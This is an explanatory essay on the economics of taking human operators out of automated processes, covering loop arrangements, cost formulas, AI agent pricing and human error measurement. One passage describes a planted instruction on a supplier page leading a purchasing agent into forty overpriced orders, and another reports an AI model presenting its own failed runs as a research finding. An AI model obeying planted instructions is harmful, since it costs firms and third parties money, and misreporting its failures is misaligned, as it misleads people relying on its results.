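# Why firms take people out of automated processes: labour cost, human error and machine-to-machine interaction

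## The operating loop and the case for taking people out of it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It can give the operator a better tool or remove the operator from the process altogether. An operator here is a person who performs, approves or supervises steps in the process. AT&T spent much of the twentieth century replacing switchboard operators with automatic exchanges. Firms have since removed operators from parts of share trading, driving and office work, and now often replace them with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal.

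Those who favour taking people out of the loop usually give three reasons: people are expensive, people make mistakes, and computers deal more easily with other computers than with people. All three are often true, but they aren't enough to justify a decision because they leave out what the operator contributed and who will do that work afterwards.

### One invoice, three arrangements

Most processes that a firm runs day after day follow a cycle called the operating loop. A person or system senses the current state, makes a decision, takes an action and observes the result, which feeds into the next round.

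Paying a supplier is an ordinary example. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for federal payment offices from the audit agency of the US Congress, splits a purchase into five stages: authorising the order, receiving and accepting the goods, receiving the invoice, approving the payment, and paying. Staff do the sensing by comparing the items, quantities, quality and unit prices on the order, the receiving report and the invoice. If the invoice is for 100 boxes but the warehouse accepted 90, they adjust the amount. An officer then authorises the payment, the treasury pays, and the result comes back as a ledger entry, a supplier's complaint or an auditor's query. Traditionally people did nearly all of this, and the authorising officer could be personally liable for a bad payment.

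Software can take over the reading and matching. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an AI agent that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the amounts, finds the supplier in the company's records, suggests an account for each line and drafts the entry. Nothing reaches the books until a person approves the draft. That person is "in the loop", meaning that the process cannot continue without them.

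A firm could instead let matched invoices go out for payment on schedule while a controller "on the loop" watches a dashboard and can halt any of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for distinguishing this position from being in the loop. The process yields no output without a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. A mandatory signature puts the signer in the loop, however routine signing has become. A manager who has ten minutes to cancel a payment is on the loop, because the money moves even if the manager is away.

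Some checks come too late for anyone to intervene in the case being checked. Under a procedure called fast pay, US agencies paid certain trusted suppliers first and verified delivery afterwards, with a ceiling of $25,000 per invoice at the time of the GAO guide. Baum and Laux count later review as a delayed form of being on the loop, because what the reviewer finds can change how the system handles future cases.

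When people are out of the loop, the process runs without anyone approving or watching it. In 1995, GAO considered a proposal to eliminate the invoice and authorise payment by matching the goods received against the goods ordered. If a warehouse scanner records the delivery and a computer does the matching, the payment can go out without human involvement.

Whether a person is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) illustrates the out-of-the-loop case with a maintenance service: sensors pick up unusual vibration in a machine, software predicts a failure, and the system dispatches a technician. The technician is still a person, but the dispatching no longer has a human operator. Baum and Laux give a similar example of a car. Its driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks the driver to confirm each one,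 and on the loop for navigation, because the car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency the driver is effectively out of the loop, because the car brakes faster than any driver could react.

Mixtures of this kind are common among AI agents too. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loop specifications, which are written instructions for a coding agent to repeat a cycle of work. Of these specifications, 36% included human approval, mainly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that involved live systems.

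### What the operator was doing

"The human" in these arrangements can do a step, approve it, or supervise many machines at once. For example, a clerk does a step by comparing three documents, an officer approves the clerk's work by signing it, and a controller supervises the payment system, seeing an individual invoice only when something has gone wrong.

The difference affects labour cost. A clerk's hours and an approver's hours both grow with the number of invoices, though each approval may take seconds. A supervisor's hours depend mostly on how many systems there are and how often they produce exceptions, the cases that the automated process was not built to handle. High volume therefore pushes organisations towards supervision. GAO observed that the number of transactions, their geographic spread and the pressure to pay promptly had made it "virtually impossible" for authorising officers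 to review every invoice, and that oversight had therefore moved from single transactions to the controls over the systems that process them. The officers kept their legal responsibility throughout. Firms that have "removed the human" have quite often also moved people from reviewing transactions to supervising systems.

AI agents tend to combine the roles in one person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is trying to finish their own task while also approving the agent's actions and judging whether each one is accurate and safe. Users who face a long run of permission requests develop what the paper calls approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve. The approval step then still takes time but may stop very little.

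### The three premises

The argument for a firm to remove the operator from a process is that an operator costs money, introduces errors and slows down machines that could interact directly, while a process without one has none of these drawbacks.

In IT Pro's *Hyperautomation is overhyped*, the Forrester analyst Bernhard Schaffrik attributes the labour-cost premise to senior IT decision makers, whom he describes as driven by "removing humans from the equation because humans are too expensive". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) attributes the human-error premise to system designers, who see the operator as "unreliable and inefficient" and think the operator should be removed. The remaining premise concerns machine-to-machine interaction, in which computer systems exchange data in a form that no person needs to read or re-enter. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like,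 and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario based on this premise, in which almost fully automated companies trade with each other so fast that waiting for human-run banks becomes a waste of time. Gwern makes a related economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: the gain from replacing the person grows as the AI gets better.

Schaffrik, Bainbridge and Critch all describe this reasoning to warn against where it leads. Their warnings don't make its premises false, but the argument is weak where it assumes that a process without the operator has none of the drawbacks. Machines also cost money and make errors, and somebody may have to check their work.

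### A decision rule

A firm that is choosing between two arrangements, the present one and one with less human involvement, can set the gains against the losses. Removing the operator pays when

*L* + *D* > *M* + *K* + Δ*E*

with every term measured per case, here per invoice. The figures in the table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Full labour cost saved: wages plus benefits, training, supervision, cover for absence and overhead, for the operator time no longer needed | 6 minutes at $40 an hour: $4.00 |
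| *D* | Value to the firm of the delay saved | Discounts for early payment: $0.50 |
| *M* | Added machine cost: software, computing, integration, upkeep | $0.60 |
| *K* | Added checking cost: human time and money spent establishing whether the machine's output is acceptable, beyond what the old arrangement spent | 1 invoice in 20, 10 minutes each: $0.33 |
| Δ*E* | Change in expected loss from errors, new minus old | $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00 |

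The expected loss *E* is the probability that an error survives all the checks in an arrangement, multiplied by the average cost of such an error. In the example, the clerk lets through a wrong payment on 0.5% of invoices and the machine on 1%, at $200 each. Switching to the machine still saves the firm $2.57 per invoice, because the gains are $4.50 and the added costs are $1.93.

A higher average cost per machine error can reverse the decision, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the machine's errors take longer to surface because nobody handles the invoices any more, and they cost $500 on average. The machine's expected loss is then $5.00, Δ*E* is $4.00, and the added costs reach $4.93, so the firm should keep the clerk.

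Labour cost is *L*. Human error affects only the half of Δ*E* that describes the old arrangement. Easy exchange between machines raises *D* and may lower *M*, since no one has to build screens and forms for a human reader. None of these three premises affects *K*, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make central to their model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that a task is safe to automate only if the machine costs less than the human wage and a human can verify the output for less than the verification is worth. They expect computing to keep lowering the machine's cost, while the cost of verification stays tied to scarce human time.

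GAO stated most of the rule in 2000. In the 1960s, US agencies began examining a random sample of small invoices instead of every one. Under GAO's test, sampling saves money if the cost of examining the sample, plus the projected losses from undetected errors on the remaining invoices, is less than the cost of examining them all. The test omits the errors that clerks miss when they examine every invoice, so it wrongly treats full human review as error-free.

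The opposite mistake is more common in arguments for automation. "People are unreliable" describes one side of a comparison, and it settles nothing until someone supplies the error rate of the alternative. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, made this precise for the job of detecting faults. Their expected-value test requires the probability of a miss and of a false alarm for the human and for the machine, together with how common faults are and what right and wrong decisions are worth. Counting only the losses from wrong decisions, the expected loss per case is

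*E* = *q* · *m* · *C*ₘ + (1 − *q*) · *f* · *C*ₐ

where *q* is the share of cases that are faulty, *m* the share of faulty cases missed, *f* the share of good cases wrongly stopped, and *C*ₘ and *C*ₐ the costs of a miss and of a false alarm.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of a firm's invoices are duplicates, and that missing a duplicate costs $200 and a false alarm costs $15. A clerk misses 20% of the duplicates and wrongly stops 1% of the good invoices. A machine misses only 10% but wrongly stops 4%. The clerk's expected loss is about $0.95 per invoice and the machine's about $0.99, so the machine does slightly worse although it misses half as many duplicates. If duplicates make up 5% of invoices, the clerk's loss rises to $2.14 and the machine's to $1.57, so the machine does better. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a firm whose suppliers send fewer duplicates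 can be right to keep the clerk even if another firm is right to use the machine.

Removal can also be partial. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the share of an AI agent's actions that go unreviewed, *a*, as something for the firm to choose. With *r* for the cost of reviewing one action, *h* for the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* for how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the expected cost per action is

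*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *h* · *a*(1 + *βa*)

If errors do not spread (*β* = 0), the cheapest choice is to review everything when *h* exceeds *r* and nothing when *h* is smaller. If they do spread, the cheapest choice can be to review only some actions, leaving a share *a* = (*r* − *h*) / (2*βh*) unreviewed. With *β* at 1.5, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is 0.3 of the review cost, but only 8% when *h* is 0.8 of it. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the general pattern is more useful than the percentages. The formula also relies on the GAO test's assumption that every reviewed action is harmless.

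### Whose costs count

Every term so far is a cost or a gain to the firm, but the costs and gains to society differ. A firm that stops paying a clerk saves all of *L*, while society gains only what the clerk goes on to produce elsewhere, which may be little while the clerk is out of work. The early-payment discount in *D* is largely a transfer from the supplier to the buyer in return for earlier cash. The social version of the rule also needs one more term on the cost side, Δ*X*, the change in expected losses to people outside the firm.

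Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which *X* is easy to see. A manufacturer lets a purchasing agent place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One supplier's catalogue page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer overpaid by about 333,000 rupees, and that loss belongs in its own Δ*E*. The rival's lost sales do not appear in the manufacturer's accounts. Darapaneni and colleagues say that a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order, whereas the agent repeated the error until someone looked.

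Catalini and colleagues consider this the main market failure of an economy of AI agents. When automation is cheap and verification is expensive, a firm can rationally deploy agents unchecked because it keeps the savings while much of the risk falls on others. Firms can also have too little reason to automate. If a machine errs less than the operator it replaces, and outsiders bore the cost of the old errors, then *X* falls but the firm gets none of the benefit, so it may keep a manual process that society would be better off replacing.

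## Labour cost: what an operator costs and what replaces that cost

The labour cost that a firm saves by removing an operator, *L* in the decision rule, includes benefits as well as wages. Wages are only about two thirds of what an employer pays for an hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that the average full-time worker in US private industry cost $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026. Wages accounted for $36.97 of that and benefits for $17.03, including $4.40 for paid leave and $3.76 for legally required benefits.

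Benefits are 31.5% of the total but add 46% to the wage, so adding only 31.5% to the wage understates what an employee costs. Leaving out some benefits also understates it. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production work, multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover health care, retirement and paid time off. At a wage of $36.97, that gives $48.06, about $6 an hour below the official figure. The gap between wages and full cost also changes over time. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that employers' health insurance costs rose 5.7% in the year to early 2026, while wages rose 3.4%.

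Full labour cost is higher than the official figures, which leave out training, supervision and overhead such as office space. Labour cost also varies a lot between industries. Compensation for a full-time worker in leisure and hospitality was $27.95 an hour, so a machine that costs less than the average worker can still cost more than a hotel porter.

Saving an operator's time saves money only if the firm pays for fewer hours or has other useful work for the operator. At six minutes per invoice, automating 20,000 invoices a year frees 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. A firm with 5,000 invoices a year frees roughly a quarter of a clerk's time but still pays the clerk's full salary.

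### A post staffed all year

The labour-cost argument is strongest for posts that somebody must fill day and night, such as a control room or a security desk. At a full labour cost of $50 an hour, staffing one such post for all 8,760 hours of the year costs $438,000.

Staffing one post around the clock also takes several people. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours each before anyone takes leave. Official US figures imply about one hour of paid leave for every 8.4 hours worked, so a person paid for 40 hours works about 36, and the post needs about 4.7 people. Leave does not raise the $438,000 annual cost, because a full cost per hour worked already includes it. If the $50 an hour covered only the wage, benefits at the US average would raise the annual cost to about $640,000.

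The firm pays for the operator's whole shift, whether or not the operator has anything to do. A night operator who acts for 20 minutes in an eight-hour shift costs $400 for the shift, or $20 per minute of action. The post is therefore an obvious target for automation, but the operator also has time to look after more than one machine.

### One supervisor for ten machines

Suppose a firm has ten machines, each with its own operator around the clock, at a total of $4.38 million a year. It then automates the routine work and keeps one person on the loop to supervise all ten. Labour cost falls to $438,000, or $43,800 per machine. With *n* machines per supervisor, the firm saves 1 − 1/*n* of the original labour cost.

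| Machines per supervisor | Labour cost per machine per year | Share of labour cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $438,000 | 0% |
| 2 | $219,000 | 50% |
| 5 | $87,600 | 80% |
| 10 | $43,800 | 90% |
| 20 | $21,900 | 95% |
| No supervisor | $0 | 100% |

Sharing one supervisor among ten machines therefore achieves 90% of the possible saving. Removing that last supervisor saves only the remaining 10%, and exposes the firm to any losses the supervisor was preventing. If those losses would exceed $438,000 a year across the ten machines, the firm saves money by keeping the supervisor. A single serious accident could cost that much. Labour cost is thus a much stronger reason to have fewer people per machine than to have none.

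For a very large fleet, the last 10% is still a lot of money. A firm with 10,000 machines and one supervisor for every ten pays $438 million a year for supervision, which could fund a serious engineering effort to eliminate that cost. Having each supervisor cover twenty machines would cut it in half.

How many machines one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need attention. Suppose each machine needs attention for three minutes an hour, at random times. Ten machines then take up half of one supervisor's time, but two or more will need attention at once about 9% of the time. A shortage of supervisors is less likely if ten of them share 100 such machines, because more than ten machines will need attention at once only about 1% of the time. Both figures assume that the machines need attention independently, but a storm or a faulty software update can stop many of them together.

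### The machine's side of the account

Set against *L* is the machine's cost, *M*. The staff who handle exceptions belong in it too, because the firm would not need them in this form without the machine. The cost per case is then

*M* = *F*/*Q* + *v* + *u* · *s*

where *F* is the fixed cost per year (development and integration spread over the system's life, plus maintenance), *Q* the number of cases per year, *v* the running cost per case, *u* the share of cases that turn out to be exceptions, and *s* the staff cost of handling one.

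In the invoice example, suppose the fixed cost is $100,000 a year and the running cost is $0.10 per invoice. One invoice in 20 is an exception that takes nine minutes at $40 an hour, or $6.00, which adds an average of $0.30 per invoice. These figures are invented, as are those for the clerk, who costs $4.00 per invoice.

| Invoices per year | Machine cost per invoice | Clerk's cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
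| 10,000 | $10.40 | $4.00 |
| 27,800 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 100,000 | $1.40 | $4.00 |
| 500,000 | $0.60 | $4.00 |
| 5,000,000 | $0.42 | $4.00 |

Below about 27,800 invoices a year, the clerk is cheaper than the software, even before the firm counts the cost of checking and errors. Above that, the software's advantage grows with volume, until its cost per invoice is little more than running costs and exceptions. The clerk's cost per invoice hardly changes with volume, so the software's high fixed costs favour large operations. Two firms can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same software solely because they process different numbers of invoices.

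When AI is sold as a service, the AI company bears the fixed cost of the data centre and recovers it from millions of users. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI's costs and capabilities. Even spread over ten years, construction would cost about four times as much per year as operation. A small firm can avoid building a data centre by renting a model by the task. It still has to pay to connect the model to its own records and handle its own exceptions, and sharing the model with other customers doesn't reduce those costs.

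### Why partial automation is often cheapest

The choice so far has been between a clerk and a machine. In practice a firm can also choose how good a machine to buy, and the last few percentage points of accuracy tend to be by far the most expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, built a model around this. With *W* for the original labour cost of a task, a firm that adopts AI pays

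*C* = [*δ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *δ*)] · *W* + *κ*

The term *δ* is the share of the task that AI could in principle do. The system replaces a share *r* of the labour in that part, and people do the rest along with everything outside *δ*. The last term, *κ*, is the cost of building and running the system. Greater accuracy raises both *r* and *κ*, but *κ* rises faster and faster as accuracy approaches perfection.

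To get from accuracy to labour saved, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

*r* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / (*H*₀ − *H*₂), up to a maximum of 1

*H*₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the case, *H*₁ is the uncertainty left after the AI system has given its answer, and *H*₂ is the uncertainty that the required accuracy allows. Suppose a scan could show any of 100 equally likely conditions, the system narrows them to three, and the radiologist must end up practically certain. The system has removed 76% of the uncertainty, so under the model it replaces 76% of the labour. The assumption that labour is proportional to uncertainty is based on experiments from the 1950s, in which people's reaction times grew in proportion to the uncertainty of a choice. It is a strong assumption for a job like radiology, because a radiologist who distrusts the shortlist and reads the scan from scratch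 saves no time.

Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size to estimate how accuracy improves. With only two categories, a small system replaced 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size replaced 91%. With 500 categories, the same enlargement raised the share from 35% to 75%. Most of the labour in an easy task is therefore cheap to replace, but the rest is expensive.

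In an invented example, a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in labour, all of which AI could in principle replace. A system costs $15,000 a year if it replaces 80% of the labour, $35,000 if it replaces 95%, and $90,000 if it replaces all of it. The table shows each firm's total yearly cost, including the remaining labour, when it pays for the system alone and when it splits the cost with others.

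| Labour replaced | One firm pays | Ten firms share | Twenty firms share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $35,000 | $21,500 | $20,750 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $8,500 | $6,750 |
| 100% | $90,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 |

A firm on its own should stop at 80% automation, because going on to 95% costs $20,000 and saves only $15,000. Full automation is still cheaper than having no machine, so a firm that compares only those two options will automate fully and spend $55,000 a year more than it needs to. When ten firms share, 95% is cheapest, and when twenty share, full automation is.

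The real estimates show the same shift. Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a survey of 3,778 people to find out how accurately workers do them. If each firm has to develop its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only 10.8% of the pay for the automatable part of these tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If all firms in an industry group share one system, the 10.8% rises to 96.7%. With one system for the whole economy it reaches 99.6%, nearly all of it (95.8%) through full automation.

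Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only where systems cannot be widely shared. They describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, which is fair, but large AI companies roughly plan to sell one model to everybody. A better reason to expect partial automation to last is that some tasks remain hard even for shared systems. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with few categories, and in the model an industry-wide system fully automates almost all of that work. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with more than 250 categories each. The same kind of system takes over less than half of that work and fully automates none of it.

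The model leaves out what a firm spends on checking the system's output, and it counts no benefit from accuracy beyond the human level. It also covers only computer vision, as did its predecessor, *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 MIT study by Svanberg and colleagues. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs 'Far' More Than Human Employees* (2026) overstated the earlier result, reporting that it showed automation to be economically viable in about 23% of jobs. The 23% was a share of the pay for visual tasks, so an employer can't use it to judge whether a language model is cheaper than a clerk.

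### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of running AI has fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

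The 13-fold figure averages quite different rates. The price of a given level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. A firm that wants to automate something AI has done well for years should plan on the slower rate. Estimates also differ by method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Benchmark questions are also an imperfect stand-in for work, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge.

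In April 2026 Axios reported that some companies were paying more for AI agents than for human employees (cited in Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). The best-known case is a team at the chip maker Nvidia, whose head, Bryan Catanzaro, said its computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Fortune, 2026). According to Landymore, Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget within the first few months, and the heaviest individual users elsewhere ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month.

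These cases are weaker evidence about replacing people than the headlines suggest. Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, a field in which computing is a basic input, so a high ratio of computing costs to payroll there doesn't show that computers do the employees' work at a higher price. Uber exceeded a budget, which may only mean that the budget was too small. Still, firms that expected cheap AI to lower their spending have reason to be surprised by their bills.

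A firm's bill can rise while the price of a given level of performance falls, because firms rarely keep buying the same performance in the same quantity. Suppose a firm pays $1.00 per task for 10,000 tasks a month, or $10,000. A year later, the same performance costs about 7.7 cents per task, so the same work would cost about $770. Instead, the firm moves to a better model at 50 cents per task and, since this model can do more, gives it 100,000 tasks a month. The monthly bill is now $50,000, five times what it was, although the price of the original performance has fallen 13-fold.

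Firms seem to be giving AI more work. Chips' total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though this measures capacity rather than use. Agents also take more steps than chatbots to answer a question, and each step costs money.

Whether a larger bill is a problem depends on what people would have charged for the same work. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the length of the tasks agents can complete has grown exponentially, but that few people ask what those tasks cost. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, the cost of AI stays at the same multiple of the human price. Analysts disagree about whether that multiple has been rising.

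For many firms, the total cost of automation also falls more slowly than the price of computing. In the invoice example at 500,000 invoices a year, the machine costs $0.60 per invoice, of which $0.10 is for running the model. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total to about $0.51, a saving of 15%. The other $0.50 covers fixed costs and staff to handle exceptions, which fall only if better AI also makes the system easier to install or reduces the number of exceptions.

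### People and agents on the same tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared the cost of people and AI agents doing the same tasks from a range of occupations. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 per task (96% less), and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39 (90% less). On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time.

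The cost comparison includes tasks that the agents failed, and a failed attempt at $2.39 is no bargain. Suppose a firm always tries the agent first, checks the result, and pays a person to redo the task if the agent has failed. With *c* for the cost of an attempt, *K* for the cost of checking it, *p* for the agent's success rate and *W* for the human price, the firm pays *c* + *K* + (1 − *p*) · *W*. This is less than *W* if

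*p* > (*c* + *K*) / *W*

If checking were free, the Claude agent would need to succeed on only about 10% of the tasks to be worth trying. If checking costs $5.00 per task, the threshold rises to 30%. Whether the agent is worth trying then depends on its success rate and the cost of human review, and hardly at all on its price. The formula assumes that the checker recognises every failure, which makes the agent look better than it is.

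AI agents' success rates on demanding work remain low but have risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index was first released, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. At a 15.8% success rate, trying the agent first on a $1,000 project saves the client money on average only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $158.

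In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers tested AI on their own jobs by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. This does not amount to a 65% saving in labour, because a person still has to find and repair whatever is wrong. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Anyone relying on the result would have had to know enough to redo the analysis. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and again none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

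Hong and colleagues did drop one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Partial automation within an organisation tends to remove a step from a job rather than the whole job.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice between a model and a person. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared models on long AI research and development tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, with an average computing cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50. At the US average of $54 an hour, $89.90 buys an hour and 40 minutes of a full-time worker's time, and $16.50 buys about 18 minutes. However, each score is the best of three attempts, while the costs are for an average attempt, so a firm that wanted the reported quality would pay about three times as much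 and need a way to recognise the best attempt. The cost per attempt may be lower than reported, because the comparison uses the full price for cached input, which is usually cheaper.

A firm can therefore make AI look expensive by using a top model where a cheaper one would do. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They designed their benchmark around fields such as chip design, finance and law, where a better answer is worth a lot. For a $4.00 invoice, the relevant comparison is with the cheapest model that reads invoices reliably.

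Studies that estimate the cost of human labour deserve more caution than those that pay people to do the work. *AlphaEval* uses a language model to estimate how many hours a professional would need for each task, has experts correct the estimate, and multiplies the hours by wage data. This is a reasonable way to cover many tasks cheaply, but any error in the hours also distorts the apparent saving.

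### So-so automation

A machine can be worth buying for a firm and still do little for the economy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their account, automation displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, but it also raises productivity, which lowers costs and increases demand for labour in other tasks. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person.

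If a machine does for $20 what a worker did for $100, the economy gains $80, which customers or owners can spend on things that other people make. If the machine costs $95, the gain is only $5, but the worker still loses the job. This second case is called so-so automation. Workers have more to fear from a so-so machine than from one that saves a lot of money, because it displaces them without creating much demand for their labour elsewhere.

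Removing the last supervisor is likely to save a firm little per job eliminated. In the example of the ten machines, if the equipment that cuts supervision from ten posts to one costs $1 million a year, the firm saves a net $2.94 million a year and eliminates about 42 full-time jobs, a gain of roughly $70,000 per job. If a further system, at $420,000 a year, then makes the remaining post unnecessary, the firm saves another $18,000 a year net and eliminates another 4.7 jobs, a gain of about $3,800 per job.

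Taxes can make automation profitable even when the machine uses more resources than the person. Before tax, a task might cost $100 if a worker does it and $110 if a machine does. If labour is taxed at 30% and machines at 5%, the firm pays $130 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, so it saves $14.50 by automating. The government collects $5.50 instead of $30, losing $24.50, so the country as a whole is $10 worse off. This assumes the worker finds equally valuable work, and the loss is larger if the worker stays unemployed. With a tax of 30% on both, the machine would cost $143 and the firm would keep the worker.

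The rates in this example are realistic. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated the effective US tax on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, and the tax on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A firm that rents AI by the task owns no equipment, but it also pays no payroll tax on the AI, which leaves much of the imbalance in place.

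Cheaper AI could move some of these technologies out of the so-so category, because a system that is barely cheaper than the worker this year may be much cheaper next year. The effect is strongest where computing is most of the cost. A supervision system whose $420,000 goes mainly on sensors, integration and maintenance will stay so-so however cheap its model becomes.

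## Human error: how it is measured and when machines err less

To compare an operator's errors with a machine's, a firm needs the human error probability, which is the number of errors people make on a defined task divided by the number of opportunities to make them. A clerk who mistypes 3 invoice amounts in 1,000 has an error probability of 0.003.

A firm can measure human error in routine work by counting mistakes. Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled published counts from medical research in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*. People who typed each record once got 0.29% of fields wrong, almost exactly the clerk's rate. Typing every record twice and comparing the versions left 0.14% wrong. People who had to pick the right information out of a patient's medical record got 6.57% of fields wrong. That is more than twenty times the rate for typing records once, so a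 firm should count errors on the particular task it means to automate.

Counting errors doesn't work for tasks that people rarely do, such as restoring power to a reactor's controls after a fault. For these, engineers use human reliability analysis. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, traces the method to 1950s studies of aircraft weapons systems. The course puts ordinary performance at one error in every 100 to 1,000 attempts, exceptionally good performance at one in 10,000 to 100,000, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. Hardware is typically much more reliable than this.

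### Base rates and adjustments

The best-known method for measuring human error is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst splits a job into steps, looks up a base error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress and training, and estimates how likely someone is to notice the error in time.

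The final edition of the handbook, from 1983, gives the probability of skipping any given item on a list of more than ten as 0.003 if people tick items off as they go and 0.01 if they don't. The probability is 0.05 if they have a written procedure but don't use it. Moderately high stress doubles the base probability for step-by-step work.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a quicker method that Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986. It starts from whole tasks, which it sorts into nine general types. Six of them are:

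| Type of task | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done fast or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
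| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practised | 0.0004 |

HEART also lists 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. Shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11, for example, and inexperience by up to 3. The analyst judges how much of each condition's full effect applies, and calculates

*P* = *P*₀ × [(*m*₁ − 1)*a*₁ + 1] × [(*m*₂ − 1)*a*₂ + 1] × …

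where *P*₀ is the base probability, *m* a condition's maximum multiplier and *a* the share of its effect that applies, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a technician restarts a production line by following a written procedure, a task with a base error probability of 0.003. The technician is slightly rushed, so the analyst sets *a* at 0.2 for time shortage, which gives a factor of 3. The technician is also fairly new, so the analyst sets *a* at 0.5 for inexperience, which gives a factor of 2. The estimated error probability is 0.003 × 3 × 2 = 0.018, six times the base rate.

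Another analyst who knows no more about the technician might set the time shortage at 0.5 and get 0.036. HEART is therefore better for comparing conditions than for predicting how many errors a particular person will make. Either analyst could tell the firm that removing the time pressure would help more than training the technician.

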